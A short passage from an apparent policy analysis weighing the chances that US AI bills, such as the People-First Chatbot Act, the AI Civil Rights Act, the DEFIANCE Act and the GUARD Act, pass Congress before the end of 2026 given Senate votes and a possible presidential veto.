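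Democrats could pass the People-First Chatbot Act or the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act in the House without Republican votes, but they will fall well short of 60 seats in the Senate. The Republicans whose votes they need there may ask for limits on lawsuits or on state laws in return.

President Trump could also veto a bill, and an override would need many Republican votes. In January 2021, Congress overrode his veto of a defense bill, which he had rejected partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Most Republicans already supported that bill, but few AI bills that impose new duties on companies have comparable support.

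Bills with Republican sponsors, including the DEFIANCE Act, the GUARD Act and several of the scam bills, are therefore better placed to pass than the Democrats' broader proposals. But they too will have to start again in January unless Congress passes them in the remaining weeks of 2026.
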